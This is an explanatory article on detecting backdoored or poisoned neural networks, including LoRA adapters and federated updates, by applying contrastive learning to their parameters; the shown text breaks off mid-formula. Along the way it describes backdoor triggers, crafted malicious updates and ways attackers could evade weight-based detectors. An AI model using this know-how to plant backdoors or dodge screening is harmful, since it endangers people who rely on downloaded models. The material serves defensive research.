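# Contrastive Learning over Model Parameters to Detect Poisoned Models

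## Poisoned models and the contrastive objective

Contrastive learning over model parameters is a method for finding tampered neural networks by comparing their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each trained model, or each update to a model, is one data point. A separate network, the encoder, maps a model's parameters to a short vector. The encoder is trained to place some pairs of models close together and others far apart. A defender then searches these vectors for poisoned models, whose training data or parameters an attacker has altered to damage them or plant hidden behaviour. Models that no attacker has altered are called benign.

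The contrastive objective comes from computer vision, where it has long been used. It has been tested much less on model parameters, so the evidence also includes work on weight-based detectors trained without it, and analysis of the training loss.

### Models from strangers

People download models they did not train from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Many of these downloads are LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes for a large model that itself stays frozen. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the adapted model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, changing it freely takes about 4.2 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, takes 65,536. Files of that size are easy to share, and Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language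 Models*, warn that users often download them without knowing that an attacker has tampered with them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, assume that the defender has only the adapter's weights, with no training data, no record of the model running and no hint of what the attacker planted.

The other setting is federated learning, in which many participants train one model together while each keeps its data private. *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Li, He and Song, 2021) describes a round of FedAvg, a widely used algorithm, in four steps. The server sends the current global model to the participants, each trains it further on its private data, each sends back the result, and the server averages the results into the next global model. A participant's contribution, called its local update, is either the change between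 the model it received and the model it trained or the gradient it computed from its data. The server never sees the data, so a participant under an attacker's control can send any update of the right shape.

Updates in one federated round share an architecture and a starting point and arrive together, so a detector can easily compare them with each other. Adapters in a repository arrive one at a time, for different tasks and often with different ranks, so the defender has to assemble a group to compare each one against.

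### Backdoors and attacks on accuracy

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the attacker adds the rare strings "cf" and "bb" to some training sentences and labels those sentences negative. The trained model classifies sentiment correctly unless the input contains one of these strings, in which case it outputs "negative" regardless of what the sentence means. The same survey lists much subtler triggers, such as whole phrases, a particular grammatical structure, a Biblical style of writing, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. A defender cannot test every possible trigger, which is the main argument for inspecting a model's parameters instead of its behaviour.

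Other attackers only want the model to get worse. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *FLGuard*, call an attack targeted if it aims at errors on a specific set of inputs and untargeted if any error will do. They also separate attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker who holds only a participant's data can flip its labels before training. One who holds the whole device can edit the update directly, sending

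$$g_m = g + \gamma p$$

where $g$ is an honest update, $p$ is a direction chosen to do harm and $\gamma$ sets how far to push. A small $\gamma$ can be enough.

A successful untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy, and the server must work out which participants caused the drop. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same when a backdoor succeeds, so the usual test set does not reveal it. FLGuard, a contrastive detector that works on local updates, is designed for untargeted attacks. Its ability to detect backdoors would have to be tested separately, because a backdoor need not push the model away from its main task.

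### A whole model as one data point

The most direct way to turn a model into a data point is to list all its parameters in a fixed order. The resulting vector keeps every parameter, but it is very long, and its order is partly arbitrary because reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their weights, can change the vector without changing the function the network computes.

Subtracting a common base model removes the part that all the candidates share. Suppose the base model's parameter vector has length 100, and two fine-tuned models each add a change of length 1, at right angles to the base and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two changes (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) is 0, but that of the two full models is $10000/10001$, or about 0.9999, so comparing the full models almost hides the difference between them. LoRA adapters and most local updates are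 already differences from a base model, so they don't need this subtraction.

Summary features compress further. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take one layer of a language model and look at the adapter's change, $\Delta W = BA$, to each of the four matrices in its attention mechanism. They compute five statistics per matrix, most of them from its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its separate directions:

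- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change (its Frobenius norm)
- the share of the singular-value total that falls to the largest one
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression on them, with no contrastive training, correctly classified all 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three base models. The test adapters were new, but the poisoned ones had the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as those used for training.

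It is less clear which features to keep than the perfect score suggests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also tests a weight-based detector without contrastive training, and reports perfect separation from simple norm statistics computed over 196 matrices of a Qwen model. Yet in the collection of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the size of the change was the weakest of the five features, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61 when used alone. (AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance.) Kurtosis alone reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in layers, base models and attacks. But their results show that it is risky to pick features by hand from one collection and rely on them for the next. A learned encoder is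 one response to that risk, though it cannot detect an attack whose trace is missing from the summary it takes as input.

### From parameters to a decision

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for images that the usual design for models follows. An encoder $f$ turns $x$, the vector that stands for one model, into a representation $h = f(x)$. A second, small network, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into $z = g(h)$. The contrastive loss compares the $z$ vectors of different items, and training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to lower this loss.

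After training, the defender discards $g$ and computes $h$ for each model. The defender can then train a standard classifier on $h$ if there are labelled examples of poisoned and benign models, or cluster the models by $h$ if there are not. FLGuard, for example, clusters each round's updates into two groups and treats the larger one as benign, which is only safe while attackers are a minority.

The head is discarded after training because the loss removes information from $z$ that may be useful later. In SimCLR a positive pair, the two items that the loss pulls together, consists of two altered copies of one image, so training drives $z$ to ignore whatever the alterations change. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier working from $h$ beat one working from $z$ by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also found that a small network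 could identify which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from $h$, but only 25.6% of the time from $g(h)$, where guessing gives 25%. For telling a clean image from one with added noise, accuracy was 99.5% from $h$ and 59.6% from $g(h)$, where guessing gives 50%. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) similarly proposes that the head acts as a filter that protects the richer features beneath it.

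These measurements come from photographs. Lee and colleagues also drop the head when working with local updates, and they give the same reason, that the head loses information. The noise result matters most here because FLGuard makes its altered copies by adding random noise to updates. If an attacker's change to an update resembles that noise, a representation trained to ignore noise will tend to ignore the attack too, and dropping the head recovers only part of the lost information.

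### The InfoNCE loss

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss that most of this work uses, and named it InfoNCE. It treats training as a multiple-choice question. Given one item, the anchor, and a line-up that contains its true partner and several others, the network has to pick the partner. In the common form with cosine similarity, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also adopts, the loss for one anchor is

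$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(u, v_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\big(s(u, v_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the vector of the anchor, the model that the loss compares with the others. The vector $v_0$ belongs to its positive, and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ to the $K$ negatives, which the loss pushes away from the anchor. During training, all these vectors are outputs of the projection head. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity and so sets how much weight the most similar negatives receive. The logarithm is natural, and the full training loss averages $\mathcal{L}$ over many anchors.

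The fraction is the probability that the current network assigns to the right answer. For example, let $\tau = 0.5$, the anchor be $(1, 0)$, the positive be $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the two negatives be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine similarity is a dot product.

| Item | Similarity to anchor | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
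| Positive | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.953 | 0.534 |
| Negative 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.358 |
| Negative 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.108 |

The exponentials add up to 9.273, so the loss is $-\log(4.953/9.273) = 0.627$. If all three candidates were equally similar to the anchor, the loss would be $\log 3 = 1.099$. Because cosine similarity is limited to the range from −1 to 1, the minimum loss at this temperature is about 0.036, reached when the positive has similarity 1 and both negatives have similarity −1. Training lowers the loss by turning the positive towards the anchor and the negatives away from it. In this example, the first negative receives most of the push away from the anchor.

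Chen and colleagues use the same loss on a batch of $N$ items with two altered copies of each. For any copy, the other copy of the same item is the positive and the remaining $2N-2$ copies are the negatives, so in a batch of 32 models each copy has 62 negatives. They call this version NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy, where "normalised" refers to the use of cosine similarity. When they used raw dot products instead, the network got better at picking the positive (about 92% correct, against 88% for their best normalised setting), but the representation got worse, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 64.4% to 57%. A low contrastive loss therefore doesn't guarantee a useful encoder, so a detector needs to be tested on actual poisoned models.

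The formula also has no term for poisoning. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible scoring function estimates how much more likely a candidate is as the anchor's partner than as a random draw. When the candidates are models, the encoder therefore learns whatever positive pairs have in common and random pairs do not. If the anchor and the first negative in the table are both benign, the loss still pushes them apart. Whether the trained space separates poisoned models from benign ones depends on which models the designer pairs.

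### Methods with similar names

The phrase "model-contrastive learning" usually refers to comparing how different models represent an image, rather than comparing the models' parameters. Li and colleagues coined it for MOON, a method that helps federated learning when participants hold very different data. MOON gives each image to three models: the participant's current model, the global model, and the participant's model from the previous round. Each model produces a feature vector, and the loss pulls the current model's vector towards the global model's and away from the previous model's. MOON aims to improve accuracy and does not consider attackers.

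*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents MCLDef, a method for repairing a model that the defender already believes is poisoned. The defender needs some clean training data (5% in the main results) and the attacker's target label. MCLDef first reconstructs a likely trigger and stamps it on clean images. It then retrains the model so that its features for a stamped image move towards the original model's features for the clean image and away from the original model's features for the stamped image. The method compares features only within one model and its repaired copy.

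FedDAB, a more recent method proposed in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to contrastive learning over model parameters. It adds a MOON-like term to the participants' training so that benign updates resemble one another more. The server then inspects parameters, but with fixed rules rather than an encoder trained on pairs of updates. It measures the average cosine similarity of each update to the others and checks whether the signs of its largest entries agree with the majority.

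MOON, MCLDef and the training stage of FedDAB must all run models on inputs to get the features they compare. A contrastive detector over parameters needs no inputs, which makes it attractive for screening a repository. The word "contrastive" also appears in work on adversarial inputs, where someone has altered the input but the model is sound. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) detect such inputs with small networks attached to the layers of an image classifier.

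A separate literature studies encoders that are themselves poisoned. Systems such as CLIP, which matches images with text, learn by contrastive training on data scraped from the web. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), reports that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of that data can plant a backdoor that later classifiers built on the encoder inherit. Although these encoders read images or text, the result is still a warning for contrastive detectors, because a server that trains its encoder on incoming updates, as FLGuard does, trains it partly on material that attackers supplied.

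## How positive and negative pairs of models are defined

InfoNCE has no term for poisoning, so the pairs have to supply that distinction, and the table sets out five ways to choose them.

| Scheme | Positive pairs | Negative pairs | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | Two noisy copies of one model | Copies of different models | None |
| Reordered copies | Two copies of one model that compute the same function | Copies of different models | None |
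| Shared labels | Two benign models, or two poisoned models | A benign and a poisoned model | Benign or poisoned |
| Benign positives only | Two benign models | A benign and a poisoned model | Benign or poisoned |
| Matched pairs | Two benign models from the same base and data | A benign and a poisoned model from the same base and data | Benign or poisoned, plus base and data |

Lee and colleagues use noisy copies in FLGuard. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) uses reordered copies, but to predict properties such as a model's accuracy rather than to find attacks. Little has been published on the labelled schemes. One detector, Sibai, comes close to using only benign positives, and no published detector appears to apply shared labels or matched pairs in a contrastive loss over parameters. Most of what follows on those schemes is therefore analysis of the loss rather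 than experimental evidence.

### What a pair does to the encoder

Write $p_i$ for the share of the total that item $i$ receives in the InfoNCE fraction, as in the last column of the worked example above. Differentiating the loss with respect to each similarity gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(u,v_0)} = -\frac{1-p_0}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(u,v_i)} = \frac{p_i}{\tau} \quad (i \geq 1)$$

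Since $p_i$ is never exactly zero, every negative gets some push away from the anchor, whatever kind of model it is.

The same fraction determines which properties of a model the encoder keeps. Recording a property lowers the loss only if positive pairs share it and negative pairs do not. If the two members of a positive pair differ in some property, such as how long they were trained, recording it makes them less similar and raises the loss. If every model in the batch has the same property, recording it adds about the same amount to all the similarities and cancels out.

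### Noisy copies of one model

FLGuard makes each altered copy, or view, by adding Gaussian noise to a random part of an update. A batch of 8 benign and 2 poisoned models, with two views of each, has 20 views. An anchor from a benign model has one positive, the other view of the same model, and 18 negatives. Four of the negatives come from the two poisoned models. The other 14 come from the seven remaining benign models and form false negative pairs with the anchor, because the loss pushes apart two models of the same kind. Across the whole batch, 232 of the $20 \times 18 = 360$ combinations of anchor and negative join two benign or two poisoned models.

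The loss therefore contains no term that brings benign models together, and with a flexible encoder it discourages them from clustering. Suppose the encoder can place models anywhere, with both views of a model at the same point, and let $\tau = 0.5$. If all the benign models sit at one point and both poisoned models at the opposite point, a defender can separate them perfectly. The loss is then $\log(15 + 4e^{-4}) = 2.71$ for a benign anchor and $\log(3 + 16e^{-4}) = 1.19$ for a poisoned one, which averages 2.41 over the batch. If all ten models instead spread out evenly, so that any two have similarity $-1/9$, a defender cannot tell from their positions which are poisoned. The loss for every anchor is then only $\log(1 + 18e^{-20/9}) = 1.08$, so training moves the encoder away from the arrangement that separates benign from poisoned models.

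Lee and colleagues justify noisy views by arguing that a slight perturbation leaves an update's true properties unchanged and makes the core properties that the data share stand out. This follows from the loss for properties shared by two views of one update, but not for properties shared by all benign updates. Recording a property that all benign updates share helps the encoder distinguish the positive from the 4 poisoned negatives, but not from the 14 benign ones. The difference between benign and poisoned updates may still be present in the encoder's output, but the loss gives it no priority over, say, which digits a participant's images contain.

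If benign updates do cluster in practice, something other than the loss must be the cause. One candidate is FLGuard's encoder, which has a single layer. A network that simple tends to map nearby inputs to nearby outputs, so benign updates that are already close to each other will probably stay fairly close after encoding.

Benign models may well start out close to one another, since honest participants in a federated round begin from the same global model and often learn similar tasks. FedDAB's extra training term is designed to strengthen this effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that this may not be enough, because some attackers align their poisoned updates with earlier global updates, which puts them near the benign group too.

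The noise could also make benign models harder to tell apart, but this effect is weaker than the noise in each parameter suggests, because the distance between models accumulates over all the parameters. Suppose two models lie a distance $D$ apart and the views add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. An observer who knew both originals and saw one noisy copy would name the wrong original with probability $\Phi(-D/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $D = \sigma$ the error is 31%, and no encoder could reliably distinguish the two. But two models that differ by only $0.1\sigma$ in each of 3,000 parameters are about $5.5\sigma$ apart, and the error drops to 0.3%.

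Another possible cause is that the poisoned updates resemble each other. In the direct edits that Lee and colleagues test, the attacker averages the benign updates it can see, alters the average, and has its participants upload the result. If the uploads are identical, no encoder can separate them, and they form a tight group even while the benign updates stay scattered. An attacker could weaken this signal by varying the uploads.

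A contrastive loss can also include the clustering assumption. In a thesis at the University of Padua, Sarkhosh uses a loss that raises the trust given to participants in large, coherent clusters and penalises high trust in small ones. FLGuard applies this assumption only after training, when it treats the larger cluster as benign. Under Sarkhosh's loss, honest participants with unusual data lose influence because they are few.

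### Copies that compute the same function

Another kind of view changes a model's parameters without changing the function it computes, whereas adding noise changes the function slightly.

Take a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, where $\text{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Listing the two incoming weights, the two biases and the two outgoing weights gives the vector $(2, -1, 0, 1, 3, -5)$. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights and biases, changes the vector to $(-1, 2, 1, 0, -5, 3)$, but the network still adds the same two terms, so $y$ is unchanged for every $x$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is $-34/40 = -0.85$, so a detector that compared raw parameters would treat two networks that compute the same function as near opposites.

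This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for any layer of hidden neurons. Let $a$ be the layer's input, $W_1$ and $b_1$ its weights and biases, $W_2$ the weights that lead out of it, and $\sigma$ an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. For any permutation matrix $P$,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 a + b_1) = (W_2P^\top)\,\sigma(PW_1a + Pb_1)$$

because reordering before $\sigma$ has the same effect as reordering after it, and $P^\top P$ is the identity. A layer of 10 neurons has $10!$, or 3,628,800, such orderings, and the counts for different layers multiply. Schürholt and colleagues point out that this yields a vast supply of valid models at almost no computing cost, whereas training new ones is expensive. They found reordering crucial to their method. They also used noise and set random stretches of the parameters to zero, and those two changes do alter the function.

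Using reordered copies as positives teaches the encoder to ignore the order of the neurons. A backdoor is part of the function the model computes, so it survives the reordering. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this fact to repair models in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, noting that a reordered backdoored model gives the same output as the original for every input, with or without the trigger. Reordered copies therefore cannot train the encoder to ignore the backdoor, which is a risk with noisy copies.

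But the training doesn't target the attack either, because the negatives are the same as for noisy copies, and 14 of the 18 negatives for a benign anchor are still benign. Two benign models that differ only in their random starting point compute slightly different functions, and the loss pushes them apart.

Defenders can also deal with neuron order before any training. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) align the models with one another and then train an ordinary binary classifier on labelled examples, with no contrastive loss. They also tried representations that do not depend on order, and found simple sorting of the weights highly effective. However, sorting can discard which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing one. If we swapped only the outgoing weights 3 and −5 in the example network, sorting each group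 of weights would give the same lists as before, but the output at $x = 0.5$ would be −3.5 instead of 0.5.

How much the symmetry matters depends on the setting. Local updates in one federated round start from the same global model, so their neurons begin in the same order. LoRA adapters for one frozen base model share its order as well, but they have a symmetry of their own. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

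$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA$$

so doubling $B$ and halving $A$, for instance, changes every number in the file and nothing in the adapted model. An encoder that reads $B$ and $A$ separately would need views of this kind. The 20 features of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not, because they come from the product $BA$.

### Models with the same label

A defender with labelled examples can remove the false negative pairs altogether. The supervised contrastive loss does this by treating every view with the anchor's label as a positive. For anchor $i$, with $P(i)$ the set of those views,

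$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp\big(s(z_i, z_a)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch. In the batch of ten models, a benign anchor now has 15 positives and 4 negatives, and a poisoned anchor has 3 positives and 16 negatives. This reverses the earlier ranking of arrangements. With $\tau = 0.5$, the average loss is 3.04 when all ten models are spread evenly and 2.41 when the two kinds are at opposite points, so training now moves the encoder towards the separation that the defender needs.

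This definition assumes that any two poisoned models should count as a positive pair, whatever the attacker did to them. For example, one model might respond to a rare word, while another has become less accurate because someone flipped its training labels. The loss includes a term for this pair that is large unless the encoder maps both models to the same place.

An encoder can map models poisoned by two different attacks to the same region in two ways. It can find a trace that both attacks leave and benign models lack, such as a weight change concentrated in a few directions. It can also learn a separate trace for each attack and map both to that region. The training loss can be the same for both solutions, so it can't be used to tell which one the encoder has learned. Only the common trace would help with an unseen attack, meaning a kind of attack that appears in no training example.

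Detectors that fit one linear boundary rely on a milder form of the same assumption, because all the poisoned models must fall on one side of the boundary. Huster and colleagues use such a detector, as do Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who separated adapters with two kinds of trigger from benign ones by a single boundary. Their result suggests that those two kinds share a trace, but attackers can use many other kinds.

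### Benign models as the only positives

A small change to the supervised loss removes most of this assumption. The formula stays the same, but only benign models serve as anchors. Poisoned models then appear only in the denominator, so the loss pushes them away from benign models without pulling them towards each other.

The next table gives the average loss for the same ten models in three arrangements, again with $\tau = 0.5$. In the last row, the benign models share one point and each poisoned model has its own, and the three points are 120 degrees apart. Losses can be compared only within a column.

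| Arrangement | Noisy copies | Shared labels | Benign positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models spread evenly | 1.08 | 3.04 | 3.16 |
| Benign at one point, poisoned together at the opposite point | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.71 |
| Benign at one point, the two poisoned models apart | 2.30 | 2.70 | 2.72 |

A detector could work equally well with shared labels or with benign positives only. When the two attacks look different, however, the loss rises by about 0.3 with shared labels and by about 0.01 with benign positives only. The smaller rise comes from cosine similarity, not from whether the attacks resemble each other. Under cosine similarity, a single point is furthest from the benign group, so poisoned models move towards it together.

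Sibai is the closest published example. Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025), in *Sibai*, built it for federated learning around a Siamese network, which is one encoder applied to two inputs so that a distance between the outputs can be computed. Karthik Shenoy, Pai and Pai (2023), in *Siamese Network Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Robust Federated Learning*, had earlier applied the same type of network to false updates. Sibai trains its encoder with a triplet loss, which in its usual form is

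$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two encoded models, $a$ is the anchor, $p$ a positive and $n$ a negative. The loss is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $m$. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai* (2025), the anchors are the global models, and training draws positives and negatives at random from the participants' local models to increase the distance between benign and poisoned ones. Presumably the positives are benign and the negatives poisoned. If so, no term in the loss pulls poisoned models together, which suits a training set that mixes four kinds of backdoor with random label flipping.

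After this stage, a second small network uses the distance between two encoded local models to estimate the probability that one of them is malicious. A large distance alone does not show which one is malicious.

Götz and colleagues simulated 520 federations, each with 11 benign and 9 malicious participants, then removed malicious models whose backdoor worked less than 45% of the time. This left 4,145 of the 4,680 malicious models, but the share removed varied by setting. When the attacker mislabelled rare images and poisoned 8% of the data, only 13 of 45 remained. They excluded weak backdoors because, they argue, these would hardly affect the global model once the server averages the updates. Models in a public repository aren't averaged, so an encoder whose negatives all have strong backdoors could miss weaker ones that still matter to the person who downloads the model.

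A detector that does not assume attacks look alike can still miss new ones. Suppose every training attack shifts one feature of the parameters, while benign models vary in another. The encoder learns to keep the first feature and ignore the second. It then places a new attack that shifts only the second feature among the benign models.

A detector trained without poisoned models avoids this failure. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022), a study of face recognition, describes one that doesn't use a contrastive loss. The method trains many networks on a clean dataset, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the weights of selected layers, and flags any network whose weights are too improbable under that fit. Such a detector can react to an unusual value in any feature it models, but it has no examples to show which unusual values are harmless.

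### Labels that stand for something else

All the labelled schemes share a weakness that does not depend on attackers. The encoder learns whatever differences separate the two labelled groups of models, and poisoning may be the least visible of them.

Suppose a defender collects 100 benign models, 90 trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and 10 trained for 10. The defender then makes 100 poisoned models and, to save time, trains 90 for 10 epochs and only 10 for 50. An encoder that records only training length classifies 90% of this collection correctly, with an AUROC of 0.90. On a new collection where half of the benign models and half of the poisoned models were trained for 10 epochs and the rest for 50, it does no better than chance.

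Encoders can detect how long a network was trained. Schürholt and colleagues used contrastive learning to train one on 100-parameter networks that differed only in random seed, each saved at many points during training. A linear model on the encoder's output explained 96.7% of the variation in epoch and 90.8% of the variation in accuracy. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, a doctoral thesis that continues this work, reports that training settings can also be predicted from such representations. The encoder had no labels for any of these properties. Labels that correlate with one of them would make an encoder even more likely to record it.

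Architecture can be even easier to detect. If a designer pads smaller networks with zeros so that all input vectors have the same length, the number of zeros identifies the architecture. When most of the poisoned models share one architecture, that number also predicts whether a model is poisoned. The models' training data can cause the same problem, for example if the benign models classify digits and the poisoned ones classify photographs. Testing the detector on models from the same collection doesn't expose either problem, because the test models have the same imbalance.

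In federated learning, poor training can be confused with poisoning even when the models are collected carefully. Raza (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, notes that an honestly trained model can have low accuracy because of the amount of data, the number of epochs or the choice of settings. If an encoder's training labels link poor training to poisoning, it will flag honest participants who have little data. The unlabelled schemes have the same problem, since an encoder trained on noisy copies records any strong difference between models, and the larger cluster may just contain the participants with typical data.

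The choice of pairs can determine whether the loss rewards or penalizes an encoder for recording training length. An encoder could map all models with short training to one point and all models with long training to the opposite point. With one positive and one negative per anchor and $\tau = 0.5$, its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.02$ if the positive has the anchor's training length and the negative does not, so it appears to have solved the task. Its loss rises to $\log(1 + e^{4}) = 4.02$ if the positive has the anchor's label but a different training length, and the negative has the other label but the same training length. This is worse than the loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$ for an encoder that ignores its input and maps every model to the same point.

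### Matched clean and poisoned models

Matched pairs apply this principle to the base model and the training data together. The designer starts from one base model and trains it twice on the same task, once on clean data and once with the attack. As a rough approximation, the parameters of the two results are

$$\theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_0 + t + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta_{\text{poisoned}} = \theta_0 + t + b + \varepsilon'$$

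where $\theta_0$ is the base, $t$ the change due to the task, $b$ the change due to the attack, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ the effects of random seeds. The two models differ by $b + \varepsilon' - \varepsilon$. An encoder cannot push them apart by recording the base or the task, because both are the same on each side. It has to use either the attack or the accidents of the seed.

To keep the encoder from relying on the seed, the designer needs positive pairs that differ only in the seed, so the clean version must be trained at least twice. The negatives in the denominator should also come only from the anchor's own base and task, because if the batch includes negatives from other tasks, the encoder can again lower the loss by recording the task. Adding positive pairs of benign models from different tasks would discourage the encoder from recording the task at all.

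Two runs that start from the same dataset can still differ in training length. An attacker who adds poisoned examples amounting to 5% of the dataset also makes every epoch 5% longer. Unless the clean run receives the same number of extra clean examples, training length again becomes a clue to which model is poisoned.

Sibai's training collection has most of what is needed to match models within a federation. Each simulated federation has benign and poisoned models that began from a common global model, and the encoder's input includes each model's distances from that global model. But the *Supplementary Material for Sibai* describes the choice of positives and negatives only as random, without restricting a triplet to one federation. Adding that restriction would be a small change to the sampling. Huster and colleagues remove part of the same nuisance from the features by subtracting a reference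 model's weights before classification, which removes $\theta_0$ but not $t$.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes how a defender could get a fully matched collection. A consumer protection authority defines a learning task, including the dataset and training settings, and trains its own pool of clean and poisoned models for it. The authority then orders a model for the same task from a commercial provider and classifies it by comparing it with the pool. This design controls for task and settings regardless of the comparison method.

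Someone who downloads a model from a stranger rarely knows its training data and so cannot build such a pool. They would have to train the encoder on matched pairs from other tasks and hope that attacks leave similar traces in the parameters across tasks. An easier way to get pairs might be to repair known poisoned models, for instance with the method of Peng and colleagues, and use each repaired model as the clean partner. The encoder might then learn to recognise the repair instead of the backdoor, so the collection would also need benign models that had gone through the same procedure. In every version, the designer chooses which attacks to plant, so $b$ covers only the attacks the designer thought of.

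## What the temperature changes

The choice of pairs determines which models the loss pulls together or pushes apart, while the temperature $\tau$ controls how hard it pushes and how it divides the push among the negatives. Without labels, most of a benign model's negatives are also benign, so this division determines how much of the training goes into separating false negative pairs.

### How the loss divides its push

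Write $s_j$ for the similarity between the anchor and item $j$, where item 0 is the positive. The InfoNCE loss is then $-s_0/\tau + \log \sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)$. Differentiating the logarithm gives the push of $p_i/\tau$ on each negative stated earlier, and the first term turns the gradient for the positive into a pull of $(1-p_0)/\tau$. Since the shares $p_j$ add up to 1, the pushes on all the negatives together equal the pull on the positive. The push on one negative therefore splits into two factors:

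$$\frac{p_i}{\tau} = \frac{1-p_0}{\tau} \cdot r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The first factor is the total push, which is less than $1/\tau$. The second, $r_i$, is the fraction that falls on negative $i$. The pushes on negatives $i$ and $j$ are in the ratio $\exp((s_i - s_j)/\tau)$. If negative $i$ is more similar to the anchor by 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times the push of negative $j$ at $\tau = 0.01$, 2.7 times at $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.2 times at $\tau = 0.5$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) proves that lowering $\tau$ concentrates the push further, unless all the negatives are equally similar to the anchor.

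### A benign and a poisoned negative

Suppose the anchor is benign and has similarity 0.95 to its positive, 0.90 to a benign negative and 0.60 to a poisoned one.

| $\tau$ | Loss | Push on benign negative | Push on poisoned negative | Benign share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.67 | below $10^{-13}$ | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 3.71 | 0.18 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 65% |

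At the lowest temperature, the loss barely separates the anchor from the poisoned model. The loss is only 0.007 because the positive's similarity to the anchor exceeds the nearest negative's by 0.05, which is five times $\tau$. The similarities are the same in every row, so the low loss does not indicate a better encoder.

Swapping the negatives gives the poisoned model a similarity of 0.90 and the benign one 0.60. The shares of the push stay the same, but the larger share now falls on the poisoned model. At $\tau = 0.01$ almost all of the push separates the anchor from the poisoned model, compared with 65% at $\tau = 0.5$. A low temperature therefore helps when a poisoned model resembles benign ones closely enough to be the anchor's nearest negative.

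Some attacks on federated learning could produce this situation. Lee and colleagues test one called Min-Max, which adds a harmful change to the average of the benign updates. The attack keeps the poisoned update no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other. Suppose the benign updates lie at distance $R$ from their average, in directions at right angles to one another. Any two are then $\sqrt{2}R$ apart. If the harmful change has length $r$ and is at right angles to all these directions, the poisoned update lies $\sqrt{R^2 + r^2}$ from each benign one. When $r$ is smaller than $R$, the poisoned update is closer to each benign update than the other benign updates are. If the encoder roughly preserves these distances, a low temperature directs most of the push at the poisoned update.

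This advantage is easily lost, though. At $\tau = 0.01$, if the poisoned negative has similarity 0.90 and a benign one has 0.92, the benign one receives 88% of the push.

### Very low and very high temperatures

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max} - s_0,\; 0)$$

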